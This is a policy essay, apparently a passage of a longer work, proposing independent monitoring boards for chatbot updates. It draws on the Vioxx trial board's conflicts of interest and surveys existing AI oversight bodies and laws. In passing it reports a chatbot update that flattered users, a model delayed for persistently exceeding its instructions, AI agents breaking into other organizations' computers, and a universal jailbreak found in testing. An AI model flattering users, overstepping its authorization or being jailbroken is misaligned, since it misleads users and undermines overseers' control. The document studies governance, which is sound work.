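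### The chair's ties to Merck

On February 7, 2000, Weinblatt filled out a disclosure form stating that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock. A week later he agreed to join a Merck advisory board on Vioxx. The contract, which he signed on March 6, provided for 12 days' work over two years at $5,000 a day, or $60,000 in all.

*Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a blog post that quotes NPR's investigation at length, adds that some patients were still taking their pills when he signed. NPR also found that a Merck employee attended all the board's meetings, including its private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. Another member, David Bjorkman, first told NPR that he had not advised or spoken for Merck while on the board. After NPR found Merck documents showing otherwise, he checked his records and found that he had given talks for the company in the summer of 1999.

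Weinblatt wrote to NPR that he had always used his independent medical judgment, and that the board had finished its task before he took the new contract. A lawyer for Merck said the employee's presence had not stifled discussion. The FDA takes a broader view of a board's task, writing in its 2006 guidance, published after these events, that a board's responsibility generally lasts until the planned follow-up is complete.

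NPR documented the stock, the contract, the employee's attendance and the two votes to continue, but it did not show that the ties caused the votes. The contract came after both votes, although a member can hope for future work before anyone offers it. Weinblatt was one of five members, and he pressed Merck for an analysis it did not want. Several experts told NPR that the board should have stopped the trial, but by then they knew what later research had found.

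So neither Weinblatt nor his critics can prove whether money influenced the decision. Conflict-of-interest rules are useful partly because they prevent this kind of dispute. If the members had owned no Merck stock and met without Merck's employee, people could have argued about the board's reasoning on its merits.

### APPROVe and the withdrawal of Vioxx

APPROVe, the trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx, tested whether the drug could prevent colon polyps. Its board recommended stopping the trial because patients on Vioxx were having significantly more cardiovascular problems than those on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004 (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). The trial had found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. An estimated 20 million Americans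 had taken Vioxx by the time it was withdrawn, and research published in the *Lancet* estimated that it had given 88,000 of them heart attacks.

APPROVe's board had an easier decision, because the trial's patients were taking either Vioxx or a placebo, and nobody could attribute the difference between the groups to naproxen. The two outcomes therefore don't show that APPROVe's board was more independent.

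Merck also ran at least one Vioxx trial with no monitoring board. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) examined deaths in the company's trials of the drug for Alzheimer's disease and cognitive impairment. In July 2001 Merck reported to the FDA that 29 of 1,067 patients on Vioxx and 17 of 1,075 on placebo had died during treatment. In another analysis, which Merck did not share promptly, the risk of death was about three times as high on Vioxx as on placebo. When the FDA raised questions that December, Merck revealed that one of the trials, protocol 078, had no board. Strict rules for members don't help if the company can decide that a product doesn't need a board.

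### Ties to an AI company

People who understand chatbots can have more kinds of ties to a developer than a rheumatologist usually has to a drug company. The rules below are suggestions adapted from the FDA's advice, and the time periods in them are guesses.

| Tie | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Shares | None in the developer, its direct rivals or its largest investors and suppliers; broad index funds are fine |
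| Consulting and speaking fees | None while serving or in the two years before |
| Research grants | None from the developer to the member's own research group; members disclose grants to the rest of their university |
| Compute credits and free access to models | Treated as grants, at their market price |
| A future job | No paid work for the developer until two years after leaving the board |
| Work for rivals | None while serving |
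| Public positions | No one who has publicly committed to an answer on the change under review; members disclose other strong views |

Shares are a common problem because AI companies often pay employees partly in stock. A former employee may know exactly how the developer tests its models and still have most of their savings in its shares. Disclosing the shares would not remove the temptation to protect their value, and the member could hardly abstain from decisions that affect the share price, because those matter most. Such a person would be better as an adviser who answers the board's questions and then leaves.

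Bjorkman's forgotten talks suggest that a board shouldn't rely on members' memories. The developer knows whom it has paid, so it could give the board's secretary a list to compare with each member's disclosures.

Compute credits let a researcher use a company's computers or models without paying. They are easy to overlook because no money changes hands, but a university group may be unable to afford the same work without them, and the company can let them lapse without giving a reason. A researcher who needs a company's unreleased models depends on it even more, because nobody else can supply them.

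The hope of a job is harder to police. An AI company may offer several times a professor's salary, and a board member may think of working there even if the company never mentions a job. The two-year ban would make that hope less immediate, but it would also discourage good candidates, especially younger ones, so the board might pay members more to make up for it.

The rule on public positions needs the most care. In a drug trial, someone who has called the drug a breakthrough clearly has a view on the question the board must answer. But most people who study AI have commented publicly on whether it is dangerous or whether a particular company behaves well. If general opinions disqualified them, few experts would be left, and a developer could use the rule to exclude its critics. A better test is whether the data could change the person's mind. Someone who has signed a letter asking for slower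 AI development could still judge fairly whether an update makes a chatbot more flattering, but someone who has written that AI companions always harm teenagers, or never do, should not judge a new companion feature. Someone other than the developer should decide these cases.

Rules about past ties don't remove the pressure to stay on good terms with the developer in future. In 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that auditors feel "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the labs. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry that it won't get access to the next model. Members of a monitoring board would have a similar worry if the developer decided every year whether to reappoint them. A single fixed term of three or four years would reduce that worry, as long as the developer could not dismiss anyone early without giving its reasons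 to an outside body.

The FDA's rules for meetings are easier to apply to AI. An engineer from the developer may need to explain a fault in the logs, but can do so in the open session or answer written questions. The board should hire its own secretary to take the minutes. The developer's staff will probably have to extract the data, because nobody else knows its systems well enough. Whoever pays the members should also pay the statistician who analyzes the data.

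### Who should pay and appoint the members

A board would be cheap compared with the cost of developing a chatbot. At Weinblatt's rate of $5,000 a day, seven members working 30 days a year would cost about $1 million. Each would earn $150,000, which could be a large part of a professor's income. Members might be very reluctant to lose that fee, so it matters a great deal who controls the money.

A developer that pays members' fees directly, as most drug companies do, can set up a board within weeks. It should agree on the fees beforehand and pay them regardless of what the board recommends. But it would still choose the members, and could pick agreeable people without breaking any rule.

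A developer could fund the board through an irrevocable trust, which it cannot take back, as Meta does for its Oversight Board. The developer could put in enough for five years, and trustees would pay the members, the statistician and any lawyers. The developer then could not punish an unwelcome recommendation by cutting that year's budget. As the money ran low, though, members would wonder whether the developer would add more, so it should have to decide at least two years before the money runs out. If the developer picks the trustees, it may still influence the choice of members.

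Under an industry levy, every developer above a certain size would pay into a common fund in proportion to its revenue or number of users. No single company could then threaten the budget. The United States chose this method in 2002 for the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. A compulsory levy needs a law, however. Companies could set up a voluntary levy, but any of them could leave after a dispute.

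The state could also assign the members, an idea that a California panel on AI policy has raised for evaluators. Officials might keep a list of qualified people and choose from it at random, and the developer would pay a standard fee. The company would no longer choose its members, but they might feel pressure from the government. An administration that dislikes a chatbot's political answers could fill the list with people who agree with it.

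An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who appoints and pays auditors affects what they report. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. For two years, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues had some factories use randomly assigned auditors instead, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements as a check. The auditors whom factories had chosen often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the random assignment contributed. A pollution reading is also easier for a second inspector to check than a judgment about a chatbot.

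In medicine, NIH rather than AstraZeneca had appointed the board that objected to the company's vaccine figures in 2021. One case isn't enough to show that a board chosen by the company would have kept quiet, but these members had less reason to worry about whether AstraZeneca would hire them again.

As long as no law requires a board, the most practical arrangement is probably a trust that holds several years' funding and an outside panel that appoints the members. Universities and medical societies could nominate the panel. The developer could object to a candidate only by identifying a specific conflict of interest, and the panel would decide whether the objection was valid. If several developers joined, they could replace the trust with a levy.

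### Finding experts without ties

The FDA warns that defining independence too narrowly may exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have often worked with companies in their field. The problem could be worse for AI, because many of the people who have run A/B tests on hundreds of millions of users did so as employees of large technology companies.

But a chatbot board would need only one or two such people. It would also need psychiatrists, a biostatistician, someone who studies teenagers and perhaps an ethicist, and most people in these fields have never worked for an AI company. They would have to learn how developers train and test a model. In the 2024 draft, the FDA strongly encourages sponsors to consider what training members need before their first meeting. A few days of training would often be better than relaxing the rules on conflicts of interest.

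Developers could also share a board. If five companies each had a seven-member board and nobody could serve on two, they would need 35 people. A shared board would need only seven, and it would notice if the same training method caused trouble at two companies. Some medical boards already oversee several trials of one product. However, a board that served rivals would know all their secrets, and each company would have reason to hire its members. It would need stronger confidentiality rules and a longer ban on members taking jobs at those companies afterward.

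If the board has to accept someone with a modest tie to the company, that person should not be the chair. At the FDA's 2001 meeting, Fleming said he generally objected strongly to votes on monitoring boards, because members should discuss a problem until they agree. A chair who guides that discussion can influence the result more than a single vote on a five-member board would. A formal vote would still be useful for a chatbot board, because it would record who disagreed.

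### Legal protection that the company cannot withdraw

Many medical experts want sponsors to cover members' legal costs. This protects members from lawsuits by outsiders, but it also makes them dependent on the company, even during a dispute with it. A member who had publicly opposed a launch might need the developer to pay for a lawyer, or might have to defend against a lawsuit from the developer.

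The trust or levy could pay for insurance instead, bought before the board begins its work. The policy should cover claims by the company as well as by users and investors, and continue for several years after a member leaves. It should not cover fraud, willful misconduct, or decisions by a member who hid a financial tie.

Insurance would not protect a member's reputation. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims involving some 47,000 plaintiffs, without admitting fault. By then journalists had published details of the board's minutes and its chair's finances. Members of a chatbot board should assume that the public will eventually read their minutes too. They should write down their reasons when they make each decision, including why they rejected alternatives.

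### Should users have seats?

Some medical boards include lay members to offer the patients' perspective. The FDA's 2006 guidance says these members would generally not be participants in the trial, because someone who had seen the interim results might stop taking the treatment. The membership section of the 2024 draft no longer mentions lay members, but it adds that a board may need experts in informatics and technology.

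The case for including users is stronger for a chatbot. A statistician can work out how many more people became dependent on the new version, but may not know what that dependence is like or what people would lose if the company changed the product overnight. Replika's users could have told its developer that many of them would feel bereaved by the change. Users could also say whether a warning is clear enough to understand and act on.

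Choosing members to represent users would be difficult, because no one can speak for hundreds of millions of people and the keenest volunteers are likely to love the product or hate it. Someone who is suing the developer has a financial conflict, however much they know about the product's harms. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company every night may find it hard to recommend withdrawing it. Neither should have a vote, but the board could invite both to speak in an open session.

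A board of nine might reasonably include two seats for users. The panel that appoints the other members could fill these seats from a random sample of users willing to serve, perhaps with one seat for a parent of a teenager. The user members would get the same pay, training and vote as the experts and follow the same rules on shares and jobs. The developer would leave every board member's account out of its A/B tests, so that nobody on the board was also a test subject.

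## Oversight bodies that AI companies and governments have now

Several AI companies have bodies that can question or stop a release, and governments have begun to pass laws on inspections and outside auditors. Each of these arrangements has some features of a clinical trial's monitoring board, but none works the same way.

| Body | Scope | Data | Stopping criteria | Power | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
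| Drug trial monitoring board, for comparison | One trial | Benefits and harms by arm | Boundaries set in advance | Advice | Sponsor usually appoints and pays |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Major releases | Briefings and reports from the company | OpenAI's risk thresholds, but it can be stricter | Can halt a release | Most members also sit on the company's board |
| OpenAI's well-being council | Healthy use of chatbots | What OpenAI shares | None published | Advice | Outside experts whom OpenAI chose |
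| Microsoft and OpenAI's deployment board | OpenAI's most capable models | Not public | Not public | Approval before release | People from both companies |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's mission | Not public | None published | Appoints four of seven directors | Trustees have no financial stake |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Posts and content policy | The disputed post and what Meta provides | Meta's rules and human rights law | Binding on posts, advisory on policy | A trust pays the members |
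| California's AI auditors (law passed, registry due by 2029) | Systems that auditors are hired to check | What the client provides | Standards still to come | Reports to the client | Some conflict-of-interest rules |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | General-purpose models | Can demand documents and test models | Legal duties | Can fine, restrict or recall | Public authority |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

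Among the company bodies, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over releases. OpenAI created it in May 2024 and made it an independent committee of its board of directors that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The other members in September 2024 were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman.

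According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leaders brief its Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee gets regular reports on monitoring after release. It can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns.

The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The commercial business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments in return for not objecting. The committee stays with the foundation, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, according to Delaware News (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025)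 keeps Kolter off the company's board but lets him observe its meetings. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring, considers this requirement the most important of the 20 concessions it counts.

The committee's remit includes everyday behavior, at least in principle. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by the news agency UNB, that the committee's concerns include the psychological effects of chatbots as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

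The public does not know whether the committee has ever used its power. Kolter, citing confidentiality, declined to say whether it had halted or changed a release (Fortune, 2025). Trial boards also meet in private, but their recommendations to stop a trial usually become public.

The committee already existed in April 2025, when OpenAI launched the update that flattered users. OpenAI's two statements about the episode don't mention the committee. One possible reason is that leaders didn't brief it on the update, since they brief it on major releases and expected this one to have a fairly subtle effect. A briefing might not have helped, because the committee relies on the company for its information and would probably have heard about the same good test results that persuaded managers to launch the update.

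The members' ties to the company are another weakness. When OpenAI made its commitments to the two states, three of the four members also sat on the company's board. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board without becoming a director of the company. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring. It also lists D'Angelo among the OpenAI leaders who own shares in Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. A monitoring board that barred its members from owning shares in the developer's largest suppliers would probably have to exclude him.

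Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the commitments protect the mission better than earlier proposals did. But she thinks directors who serve on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

### Who held back models in 2026?

OpenAI delayed two models in 2026, but public accounts don't show that the committee was responsible. In August the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its risk scale. It expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks later, with added protections.

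On September 28, OpenAI delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers were worried. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorized behavior. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to the researchers' concerns and does not mention the committee.

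Under OpenAI's normal procedure, employees do most of the work. A Safety Advisory Group drawn from several departments assesses the risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders (OpenAI, 2025). The chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the committee can intervene. OpenAI has since split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that senior people in the teams that ship the product now decide whether to stop a model, and that OpenAI has not named them.

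The September delay is still encouraging because OpenAI listened to its researchers, whereas in April 2025 it overruled its uneasy testers. But the researchers were worried about an AI agent exceeding its instructions, a danger already in the news. There seems to be no public record of a comparable delay over flattery.

A refusal at Microsoft is better documented. Microsoft employees review sensitive uses of its AI and have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including 450 in the past year. They once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras, according to the law professor Stavros Gadinis in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). This review group resembles the employee committee that Ryan Calo proposed in 2013. It can build up experience over hundreds of cases, but judging whether a use is acceptable is different from monitoring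 what happens to people after a product changes.

### Advisers on well-being

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI focuses more closely on the harms in question. OpenAI announced it in October 2025 with eight members, who study subjects such as mental health and how children use technology. They advise the company on healthy chatbot use, and OpenAI remains responsible for the decisions. The members seem well qualified to judge whether an update is making people dependent, but OpenAI did not promise them A/B test results or a vote on launches.

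The council's advice has become public at least once. In March 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the members had unanimously opposed a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, partly because users might become emotionally dependent. OpenAI had postponed the feature, and later that month the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. Employees and investors also had doubts, so it is hard to tell how much the council's objections influenced the decision.

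### The board that Microsoft bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to approve the release of OpenAI's most capable models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without asking the board first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to *The New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that Bing had run small tests with the early GPT-4 before the board reviewed them.

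OpenAI's own directors had trouble finding out what the deployment board had approved. According to a 2025 book about Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the deployment board had cleared three enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents and found that it had cleared only one.

A monitoring board would need to know about small experiments like the Indian tests. If it hears only about the tests that a company submits, it can't find the others. The charter should therefore give the board's statistician an automatic log of every model version shown to users and the number of people who got it. The statistician could compare the log with the list of approved tests in a few minutes. The charter should also require the board to publish a list of its approvals, so that directors don't have to rely on an executive's memory.

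### Anthropic's trust

To protect its mission, Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint and remove four of its seven directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

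The trustees can replace directors who neglect safety, but unlike a monitoring board, they don't review updates. Even the directors' role in a release is unclear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule giving the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model. Frazier also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and noted that the founders had helped select the first ones.

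Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, two members of Meta's Oversight Board, criticize the trust more harshly in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026). They consider it innovative but object that its governing agreement is secret, that its trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders have poorly understood powers to override it. Trustees with one-year terms are in much the same position as board members who depend on frequent reappointment.

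There seems to be no public case of the trust stopping or changing a product. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release, and gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. It widened access in July, after the federal government agreed. Gadinis describes this as the company's decision and doesn't mention the trust.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can and cannot decide

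Meta's Oversight Board has a longer public record than any of these bodies. Meta must comply with the board's rulings to restore or remove particular posts, but the board can only make recommendations on broader policy. Yoshino and Lemos count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. That percentage is hard to interpret because "in part" could cover a wide range of changes.

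In March 2026, the board also advised Meta on expanding Community Notes, a program in which users write corrections to posts. It warned of human rights risks in extending the program to more countries, but Meta was not required to follow the advice.

A chatbot board would need its strongest power over model updates, which affect all users, rather than over individual answers. If it ruled that one answer was too flattering, the model would go on giving similar answers to everyone else. It would also need different evidence from a board that reviews social media posts. People can judge a disputed post largely by reading it and learning its context, but nobody can tell from one conversation whether an update has made flattery more common.

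Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up independent bodies with irrevocable funding. Members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. They would publish their reasons, and the company would have to respond publicly to both binding decisions and recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos sit on the board they recommend as a model, so they have some interest in its reputation, but their advice is sensible and would prevent many of the problems with members' independence.

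Their list does not include access to data. A company could follow every item and still show the members only its own summaries. A board that reviews chatbot updates needs the right to see A/B test results at least as much as it needs secure funding.

### California's laws and proposals

California's main law on advanced AI is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own safeguards while government bodies check their claims, and notes that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

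SB 53 is a poor fit for overseeing everyday AI behavior because it defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An update that made a million people slightly more dependent on a chatbot would not meet this definition, because the harm would be spread across a million separate conversations.

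Developers must follow the framework they publish, so describing a monitoring board in it might make that commitment enforceable, although perhaps only for catastrophic risks. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

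California enacted two more laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations," which would have proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also consult working groups on standards, according to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, auditors must register before selling audits covered by the law, and the public can report an auditor's misconduct.

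The independence rules in AB 1405 are weaker than those in an earlier draft, which barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit. The law also bars auditors from auditing a client when a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, but they could still start negotiating for a job with the client within days of finishing the audit.

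The official summaries of the two laws do not mention any requirement that developers hire an auditor. MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state on September 18 to speed up both laws. He then appointed four experts to suggest next steps.

Their recommendations, published in November 2026, are still only proposals. They would make independent testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment, with the state setting the minimum standards, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists further details:

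- The state would license auditors and could revoke the license of one who was not independent or competent enough.
- The state might assign auditors to companies, so that companies no longer choose their own.
- Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical safety incidents.
- Officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.
- Protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.

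Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with them on incident reports and shutdown powers.

The experts' proposals respond mainly to AI agents that broke into other organizations' computers, and would need changes to be useful against flattery. The 48-hour deadline would have expired before OpenAI began its rollback in April 2025, so it is short enough to be useful, but only if the state counted a sudden change in behavior as an incident. An emergency shutdown would be the wrong remedy for most behavior changes. Turning off ChatGPT because it had become too agreeable would take the service away from hundreds of millions of people, when restoring an earlier version would have solved the problem. Legislators could add a narrower power to order a rollback.

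### Laws that reach everyday behavior

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the models behind most chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

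The strictest of these duties apply to the most capable models and concern "systemic" risks. An official code of practice lists four that developers should examine in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest of these to sycophancy, but the code mainly covers manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behavior of large numbers of people or important decision-makers, while a flattering chatbot tends to agree with whatever each user already thinks.

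The AI Act has also banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploits people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. It applies only when the AI distorts people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. To show that an update had done this, a regulator would probably want to compare users who got the update with users who didn't.

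Laws on companion chatbots deal with dependence more directly. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to software and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. An early draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people chatting, but legislators removed that provision.

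Washington State passed a law in 2026 that comes closer to banning flattery. From January 2027, it forbids companion chatbots from drawing minors into an emotional relationship through manipulative techniques, including excessive praise meant to make them attached. In September 2026, California placed further restrictions on chatbots to protect children.

These laws set minimum standards that no company can negotiate away, which is more than a voluntary board could do. They are less useful for judging a particular update. For example, crisis referrals might rise because a larger share of users are in crisis, because the software has become better at detecting them, or because the product has more users. An annual total doesn't show which of these happened, and it arrives long after the update.

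### A standards body for the industry

In September 2026 politicians in Washington were discussing several new federal bodies, three of which Gadinis describes. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause until the government had set up a new cabinet agency. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, wanted an office that could block a model's release. The Treasury wanted an AI regulator that would report to a Treasury official and be modeled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision.

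Gadinis objects that all three would put a presidential appointee in charge. Gadinis reads the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* to mean that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. An official who blocked a model the president favored could lose their job.

Gadinis would instead copy how accounting sets international standards. An international committee of accountants began writing standards in 1973, and for 25 years it was essentially a club. It changed after the US securities regulator refused to recognize its rules. From 2001 its successor, a board, had full-time members who had given up their positions at firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

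An independent standards board could spare monitoring boards many arguments. It could define how to measure flattery, how long a developer must keep some users on the old version, and which changes need a full review. Companies would then find it harder to pick whichever measure made their update look good. But even with standards written and compliance checked, someone would still have to read each week's results and decide whether to pause. The accounting example also suggests that creating such a board could take a long time, since moving from the club to the independent board took 28 years.

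### Would regulators, auditors or courts do better?

The case for leaving this monitoring to public authorities is strong. A company can abolish a voluntary board or never create one, and the least careful developers are the least likely to want one. A regulator covers all developers and doesn't need their consent.

Regulators can also act quickly. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. The European Commission worried that the app would be addictive, especially for children, and objected that TikTok had not done the risk assessment that EU law required before launch. On April 22 the Commission threatened to suspend the rewards, and two days later TikTok suspended them. That August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

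The Commission's action was faster than most trial boards and had legal force. But the breach was easy to show because TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment beforehand. If TikTok had submitted one that looked adequate, officials might have needed to prove the harm. A monitoring board can ask for a week's pause even when the evidence is too weak to support a legal finding.

Regulators also pose political risks, since an official with the power to undo a behavior change could use that power to suppress answers the government dislikes. A board with no government members would give critics less reason to suspect this, though it might have its own biases.

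Auditors have technical skills that most regulators lack, and some already work with unreleased models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent a month in spring 2026 working with unreleased models at four companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and published its finding of a universal jailbreak, a method for getting around the model's safeguards. These evaluators can find out what a model can do, but they don't see how millions of people respond to it. They also rely on the companies for access, and private auditors usually rely on the companies for income.

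Courts can force companies to hand over documents and pay victims. In November 2025, a court filing in a case against Meta revealed a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the plaintiffs, Meta ended the research and did not publish it. Meta said the study's method was flawed. The public learned about the results only because of the lawsuit, five years after the study.

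The threat of a lawsuit may make developers more careful. An early version of SB 813 would have reduced that threat. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators removed the provision. They might offer similar protection to companies that accept a monitoring board, but then the board's approval of a bad update would make it harder for victims to win compensation.

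Large medical trials have monitoring boards even though medicine already has regulators, ethics boards and courts. The FDA usually leaves the review of interim results to these boards, and an AI regulator could divide the work in a similar way. The regulator would require a board for the largest developers, receive the board's objections and punish companies that hid data from it, while the board would review the results.

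### Does anyone outside the companies see results by arm?

Supporters of a monitoring board can reply that no regulator, auditor or court routinely sees a chatbot's results broken down by test group during a rollout. This seems true, though companies and regulators may have unannounced arrangements.

Regulators already have some powers to ask for such results. The European Commission can demand information from developers under the AI Act, which could include A/B results. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. But officials use these demands to investigate what a company has already done, and the demands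 don't give them a regular look at upcoming updates.

Published safety reports don't fill the gap. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with its predecessor in some detail. For instance, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The overview doesn't report whether users became more dependent or received more flattery, and it doesn't compare people randomly assigned to each version.

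OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may come closest to an independent monitoring board, since it receives reports on monitoring after release. OpenAI has not said whether these reports show the results for each group in a test separately. Most of the committee's members are also directors of the company.

Outside AI, a regulator has supervised a large technology company's experiment. In its Chrome browser, Google planned to remove third-party cookies, small files that let advertisers follow people between websites. Britain's competition regulator feared this would favor Google's own advertising business. In 2022 the regulator accepted legally binding commitments from Google to involve it in the tests and to wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, while the regulator reviewed the evidence. The regulator could extend the wait to 120 days.

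In January 2024 Google restricted the cookies for a random 1% of Chrome users, and advertising companies sent the regulator results comparing these users with others. Google later gave up the plan, and the regulator released it from the commitments in 2025. The tests measured effects on advertising, which are much easier to measure than loneliness or dependence. Still, a public authority received comparative results while the change affected only 1% of users, and it could make the company wait.

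The reply is therefore correct about how governments oversee chatbots now, but a regulator might still be able to do the job. In September 2026, for example, California was considering a requirement that AI companies let independent verifiers work inside them, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). Those verifiers could read A/B results as they came in if the law gave them the right. The proposal has them checking safety frameworks and evaluations, so legislators would have to add everyday behavior.
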